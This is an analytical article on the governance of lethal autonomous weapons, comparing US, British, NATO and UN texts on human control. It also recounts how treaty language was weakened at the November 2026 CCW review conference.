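The Pentagon is reorganising to use many more drones. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets out the timetable. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October. A new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo says the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass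 legislation.

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that American weapons should cost less than what they destroy. The mission does not specify who may approve the weapons' attacks. The command could still affect who decides, because if it produces drones faster than the force can train people to supervise them, commanders will have a strong reason to let the drones operate unsupervised.

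### British and NATO wording

Britain's main policy is *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2022. Britain opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". Involvement throughout a weapon's life need not mean involvement in every attack, although the phrase sounds stricter than the American wording because it covers every stage from design to use. The ministry does not require a person to supervise each weapon in real time and argues that such supervision could be a needless constraint, for instance when defending a ship against missiles. People can instead exercise control by setting the limits within which the weapon operates.

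A British commander could therefore probably launch the tank hunter too, if the limits set in advance were tight enough for the location. The policy gives no test for when such limits stop being enough, so the judgment would depend heavily on the commander's advisers.

NATO has no common rule on autonomous weapons comparable to the American directive. In 2021 its members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence. One calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Another requires that people can detect unintended behaviour and take steps such as switching a system off. If members applied this requirement strictly, they could not use a weapon that nobody can communicate with after launch. But the same principle calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, which members could interpret broadly, and a self-destruct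 timer might satisfy it. The principles concern all military AI and leave the approval of targets to NATO's existing procedures and to national rules.

### The UN expert group's report

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

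Paragraph 25, whose wording Sari examines in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The system can identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The tank hunter fits this description even though a commander carefully planned the search, because no operator has to intervene. Since the description depends on what a system can do, it seems to cover a weapon that an operator currently supervises but that could attack without them. It also seems to leave out a gun that only shoots down uncrewed drones, since nobody dies. The description only determines which weapons the rest of the report covers, and fitting it does not make a weapon unlawful.

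Sari is more concerned about the words "operating together". GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, required the combination to be "functionally integrated". That would have excluded a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the new phrase meant the same. Sari doubts this, because a modern force may link many sensors and programs in changing combinations, and any of them might now count as part of the weapon. States might then have to review them all under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a legal review of new weapons. This could be useful for target-selection software and close to what CSIS wants, but Sari thinks it is unclear whether states intended it.

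The report's main requirement of people is "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law. Earlier drafts asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Three days before the group adopted the report, Human Rights Watch asked it to apply the word "human" to both control and judgement, in a statement titled *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Otherwise a government might argue that software can supply the control. Greece also preferred the earlier order but, according to a United Nations transcript, told the group it could accept the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

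The timing of that control matters more for the tank hunter. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked whether people could sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before a system selects its target. The answer in the final report seems to be yes. A few days later, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Italy said the report recognised control and judgement that people exercise "directly or indirectly". Turkey said, in another United Nations transcript, that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. On these readings, a commander's decision at launch can be enough control.

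States dropped several safeguards from the report to reach consensus. Brazil complained that the final version no longer mentioned the need for weapons to be reliable and predictable, or for people to be able to trace their use. It also lacked a clear ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement, and of any mention of ethics. France listed topics that still needed work, including limits on a system changing its own mission parameters.

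Some of these omissions should worry defenders of the approved process at least as much as their critics. Commanders cannot foresee the effects of an unpredictable weapon, and the limits they approve do not bind a weapon that can change those limits itself. The report accepts control exercised in advance but omits part of what would make it effective.

### Which position each text favours

The table compares these texts with the treaty rules that the ICRC proposes, which are stricter about attacks on people.

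| Text | What people must decide | When | Closest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Whether the force may have the weapon, and whether to use it in this case | Before development, before fielding and at launch | Control lies in the approved process |
| NSPM-11 | Nothing specific about attacks; the government, not its suppliers, sets policy | Not stated | The approved process, with few limits |
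| British policy | Whatever human involvement suits the context | Throughout the weapon's life, but not necessarily during each attack | The approved process |
| NATO's principles | How to use AI with care, and when to switch it off | Depends on members' own rules | The approved process, with some supervision |
| UN expert report | How to use the weapon lawfully, through "control and human judgment" | Apparently at launch or earlier | The approved process, though critics could build on it |
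| ICRC's proposals | Whether to attack particular people; for objects, whether the whole search will be lawful | Before each attack on people; at launch for objects | A person must judge each attack on people |

No text in the table adopts Arkin's position that machines may make the judgement if they make fewer lethal mistakes than soldiers do. NSPM-11 says AI is expected to allow precise operations that harm fewer civilians, but does not make this a condition of using autonomous weapons. The American directive requires tests of whether a weapon works as intended. It does not require a comparison with a human crew, so a weapon could pass the tests and still kill more civilians by mistake than the soldiers it replaces.

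The UN General Assembly has also passed non-binding resolutions on the subject. In resolution 80/57, it reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and added that new technologies might help protect civilians in some circumstances. Advocates of all three positions could support both statements.

### Arguments over a treaty

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions. It accepted that humans must control these weapons but wanted each state to choose how. It also argued that they could reduce harm. The United States wanted more expert work on how existing rules apply, and voluntary exchanges about states' own practice. India warned against stigmatising new technology and wanted any framework to reflect states' different security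 situations. Singapore hoped for binding rules but argued that a premature treaty would achieve little if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out.

Austria argued, in effect answering Russia, that leaving the matter to each state would produce many national interpretations and weaken the law. New Zealand wanted common obligations that would last. Mexico argued that the technology was moving too fast for another round of discussion. The expert group's chair told Reuters, in a March 2026 report carried by ThePrint, that supporters also want to close what they see as gaps in accountability.

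Russia is right that existing law applies to every launch, but this does not settle what the law requires. A treaty could, for example, resolve the disagreement between the ICRC and Jensen over whether a machine may ever apply the proportionality rule. It could also clarify which precautions a careful commander must take, though it would not close every gap in accountability.

The history of anti-personnel mines partly supports both Singapore and its critics. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban, yet most other states destroyed their stockpiles, and mines became much harder to buy and sell openly. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A ban on autonomous weapons might similarly restrain many armies for years, then lose member states when those states expected to fight.

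### The November review conference

Supporters of a treaty had hoped that the CCW's review conference in Geneva would open negotiations. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the expert report a sufficient foundation, despite its faults. More than 70 states accepted the experts' work as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. Jurist reports that by the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort.

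Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the drafting through the last night. Løvold plainly wants a treaty, but the account is detailed about the changes in wording:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. It would mainly specify and codify existing law and add new rules "where appropriate".
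3. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a binding protocol.
4. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text said "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. That would remove the veto but also make it easier for the United States and Russia to stay away, which worries Singapore.

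"Elaborate" still obliges the group to produce a text, and supporters can propose prohibitions for it. But because the group works by consensus, any opponent can block those proposals and can also stop the text from becoming binding.

A binding protocol could also require less of commanders than a voluntary framework. If states made the September report law as written, a commander could still launch a weapon against any tank in a set area until noon and learn afterwards whom it had killed. Critics who want a person to approve each attack on people would have to get that requirement into the text as well as make the text binding.
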